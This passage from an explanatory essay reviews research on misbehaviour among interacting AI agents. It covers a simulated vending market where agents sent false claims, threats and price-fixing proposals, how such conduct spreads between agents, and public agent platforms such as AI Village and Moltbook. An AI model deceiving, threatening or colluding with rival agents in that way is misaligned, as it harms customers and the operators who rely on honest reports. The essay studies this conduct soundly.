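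The experiment also used each company's cheaper models because running them continuously for 15 days is expensive, and newer or larger models may behave differently. Every agent's prompt named the model it ran on, which could have affected its behavior. There was no control with a single agent, so nobody knows how a Gemini agent would behave after ten days alone.

### A year of emails between competitors

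A simulated market gives a larger sample. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails from 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena. Each run usually had four agents, which operated rival vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They ordered stock, set prices and could trade goods or money. Their instructions told them to run a profitable business and didn't mention honesty or collusion. Thirteen models took part across the runs.

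Li and colleagues counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. In one example, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 emailed an agent running Gemini 3 Pro to suggest that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. A language model classified the emails without seeing which models had written them, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records.

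By this standard, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and every run contained some. About two-thirds of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, most often about payments or deliveries. Many may have been careless rather than dishonest. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against a bank record, but their reasoning confirmed a bad intention in only 33 of the 218 misaligned emails for which reasoning was recorded.

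The most useful evidence on contagion is that an agent was more likely to send a counterparty a misaligned email if at least one of the last five emails from that counterparty had been misaligned. The odds were 1.65 times as high, so for an agent whose emails would otherwise be misaligned 10% of the time, the figure would rise to about 15.5%. Some of this increase could arise because badly behaved agents happen to write to each other. When Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, the odds ratio fell to 1.42 but remained statistically significant.

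An effect of this size wouldn't make misalignment grow without limit. Suppose the effect is entirely causal, and every agent sends 10% misaligned emails after a clean exchange and 15.5% after a bad one. The share of misaligned emails then rises until it settles at about 12.7%, roughly a quarter higher than it would be without contagion. The data fit limited spread, since misaligned emails became less common over the year. Their odds fell by about 10% every 30 days, which leaves the odds at around a quarter of their starting level after a year.

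Low stock mattered about as much as contact with misaligned agents. Agents low on stock had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending a misaligned email. When other language models classified the emails, this estimate fell to between 1.3 and 1.4 and was no longer clearly different from no effect. Falling revenue made no detectable difference, but the revenue data were limited.

More capable models did not behave consistently better or worse. A model's rank by profit when working alone had almost no correlation with its rate of misaligned emails (−0.07, over 12 models), and stronger models didn't single out weaker ones. Provider was also a poor predictor, since average rates for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models were between 11% and 15%, while individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. An operator who chooses models from several companies without checking each one could get models from either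 end of that range.

Li and colleagues also asked whether agents behave differently towards agents from their own provider. They found no difference in their main analysis, but when they used one of the two alternative classifiers, the odds of an email being misaligned were 1.71 times as high between agents from the same provider. They treat the question as unresolved.

The study compares profit in these competitive markets with profit when agents work alone, and finds that it is lower under competition. It doesn't compare them with markets run by copies of a single model, so it can't show whether mixing makes such a market more honest. Li and colleagues do cite Keppo and colleagues (2026), who found that price collusion between AI agents weakens when the agents are as varied as they typically are in real deployments. Less collusion is good for customers, but it may happen because the agents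 fail to coordinate, not because any of them object.

### What public platforms can show

Some groups of agents run in public for far longer than any experiment. AI Village, a project of the British non-profit AI Digest, had 15 agents on different models and had been running for 435 days when Shaastra described it in June 2026. After each session, every agent adds a summary to its own memory document. In one episode, a DeepSeek agent responded impatiently to a GPT agent that was struggling with a video game, put itself in charge and demanded a status update every 30 seconds.

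Here observers know which model is behind each agent, and the memory documents give them a long record of how each one changes. Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of AI Digest, likens the village to an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study. But there is no second village made up of copies of a single model to compare it with, so observers can see that a kind of behaviour occurs between different models without being able to tell whether mixing them caused it.

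Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is much larger and harder to interpret. People set up the agents and write their instructions, and the agents post, comment and vote. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), De Marzo and Garcia analysed the activity of about 46,000 of them. As on sites for people, a small share of posts attracted most of the attention, and interest in a post faded with time. Unlike on those sites, upvotes grew more slowly than comments.

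Patterns like these provide little evidence about the effects of mixing models. A few popular posts would dominate whether the agents ran on one model or on twenty, because in almost any population, posts that are already popular attract more attention. To learn whether different models correct or worsen each other's drift, researchers would need to know which model wrote each post, and the site doesn't reliably show this.

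Researchers could try to infer the model from the writing, as Roytburg and Ippolito's classifier did, but that classifier had only five known models to choose from. Labeling errors make models look more alike than they are. If two models are equally common and a classifier labels a share q of accounts correctly, the measured difference between them is 2q − 1 times the true difference. At that classifier's accuracy of 92%, the measured difference is 84% of the true one. At 60%, which may be more realistic when the list of models is unknown, it is only 20%, and researchers could easily miss a real difference in conduct.

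Human steering is harder to correct for. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) looked for it using the timing of posts. Agents running on their own tend to post at regular intervals, and a person's prompting disrupts that pattern. None of the viral episodes in the study, which included agents founding religions and declaring hostility to humanity, began with a clearly autonomous account. When one agent appeared to corrupt others, several people may often have been prompting their agents to join in for fun.

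Steering would distort the comparison between models even if every account were labelled. People choose both the model and the instructions, and someone who wants a provocative agent may pick a model with fewer restrictions. Conduct that the agent's owner asked for would then look like an effect of the model. Researchers avoid this problem in controlled experiments by giving every model the same instructions.

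*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also studied Moltbook and found that individual agents adapted very little to those they interacted with. If so, agents there can do little to correct each other's drift or spread it, and sharing a platform isn't enough reason to assume that agents influence each other. The finding is harder to apply to a workspace where ten agents depend on the same budget and can't ignore one another for long.

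Forced model changes could provide better evidence than any of this. When a company retires a model, many accounts may have to switch to its successor within days, while their instructions and the accounts they interact with stay the same. If the platform recorded the switch, researchers could check whether behaviour then changed more in accounts that often interact with the switched ones than in accounts that rarely do. This would not be a randomised experiment, but people's choice of model would no longer explain the result.
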